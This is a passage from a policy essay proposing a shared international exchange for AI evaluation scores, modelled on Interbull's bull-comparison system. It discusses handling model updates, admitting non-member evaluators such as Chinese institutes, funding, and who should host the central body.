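ICAR recommends estimating new correlations each time if possible, and certainly when a country changes its methods or the spread of its bulls' scores changes by more than 5%. But with only 20 or so shared models, monthly re-estimates could change rankings just because of noise in the correlations. An AI centre should keep the correlations fixed between the yearly test runs unless an evaluator changes its protocol.

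The April test run would also be a good time to try out new capabilities. Interbull asks countries which traits they already measure and would like to compare, then considers the methods, costs and fees. At a 2023 workshop, most participants saw little use for comparing bulls on gestation length, because they considered it a tool for managing cows rather than choosing bulls. An AI centre could similarly ask which tests evaluators already run and which comparisons would affect a decision.

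### When a model changes between runs

A developer may update a model a week after the monthly run. The new version should get its own identity, linked to the old one, and shouldn't inherit the old version's score, because even a small update can remove a safeguard or add a skill.

If only one evaluator has tested the update, the centre can convert that score for the others and mark the result as provisional. Interbull does something similar with young bulls, which get international values based on DNA until they have enough daughters for an official MACE proof. An AI model's provisional result could lapse after, say, three months, so that the estimate doesn't become permanent if nobody runs a proper test.

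Unannounced changes are harder to handle. A developer can change a closed model's weights, its safeguards or the way it is served without changing its name. The record should therefore include the dates of the test. Evaluators could also repeat a small set of questions each month and open a new record if the results change by more than chance would explain. This would miss small changes, and changes to skills that those questions don't cover.

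### Absent countries

China is the most important country outside the Network, which also lacks India and all of Latin America. Foreign evaluators can still test Chinese open-weight models, as they have with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but they can't easily test a closed Chinese model without its developer's help. Members also can't learn how their own models perform under a Chinese institute's protocols. China's absence also removes a possible check on bias, since a Chinese evaluator would have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in an American score for a Chinese model.

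The exchange could accept results from any evaluator that tests the anchor models and completes the public part of the record, whether or not its government belongs to the Network. The Interbull Centre's validation service for European organisations outside Interbull is a precedent. Open-weight anchors make this practical because a Chinese institute, for example, could download and test them without asking permission.

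Open participation would also let in careless or dishonest evaluators. At first, the centre could send a newcomer scores converted to the newcomer's scale but give the newcomer's results no weight in anyone else's estimates. Once the newcomer had passed the same drift tests and blind retests as the others, its results would start to count.

### Who pays

The Interbull Centre's 2016 turnover was about $37,000 for each of the 35 countries it served. An AI centre that only collected records and did the calculations might not cost much more, though it would probably need to spend more on security.

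Testing the anchor models could cost much more than running the centre. If one attempt at an agent task costs $200 and a test has 40 tasks, running 20 anchor models through it once costs $160,000. Ten institutes would spend $1.6 million doing this for one capability. The exchange should start with cheap tests and use only a few anchors on expensive ones, even though this makes the conversions less precise.

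Shared results can also save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests already in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even excluding the agent tests. An institute that reuses another's result for an old model can spend its budget on testing a new one.

It seems best for governments to pay the centre a fixed yearly fee, with help for poorer members so that they can test the anchors too. Developers benefit from comparable scores and could contribute, but their money should go into a common fund, because evaluators would have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose which one to pay. Giving developers votes on the committee could also leave a few companies in charge of their own comparison, since five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that evaluators tested most often, according to Batzner and colleagues. Developers could advise the committee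 on technical questions instead.

### The case against a single central body

A single body that wrote the tests, ran them and published one official ranking would be simpler, but it would have serious weaknesses. As with a single shared protocol, its mistakes would affect every score. Its store of secret questions would be an obvious target for hackers. Developers would have only one set of tests to train for. The government that hosted or funded it could pressure it or cut off its funding.

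Relying on agreements between pairs of countries also has drawbacks. Ten evaluators would need 45 agreements, and a small institute might struggle to get even one. Two agreements might also use different names for the same model, or calculate reliability differently, so their results couldn't be combined.

Interbull centralises only the identification of bulls, the checks and the joint calculation, because countries can't do these separately. An AI exchange could centralise even less. Most summary scores are public, so if the centre released its code, a university could repeat the calculation and publish its own version. Secret tests could stay with the institutes that wrote them.

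The host shouldn't be one of the institutes whose scores it compares. UK AISI and CAISI have the expertise, but either would have to decide what to do when its own results failed a check. A university under contract to the Network, as the Swedish university is to ICAR, would have less of a conflict of interest. It would still need a rule for removing a major member's scores when they fail a check, and the members should agree on that rule before anyone knows whose scores will be removed first.
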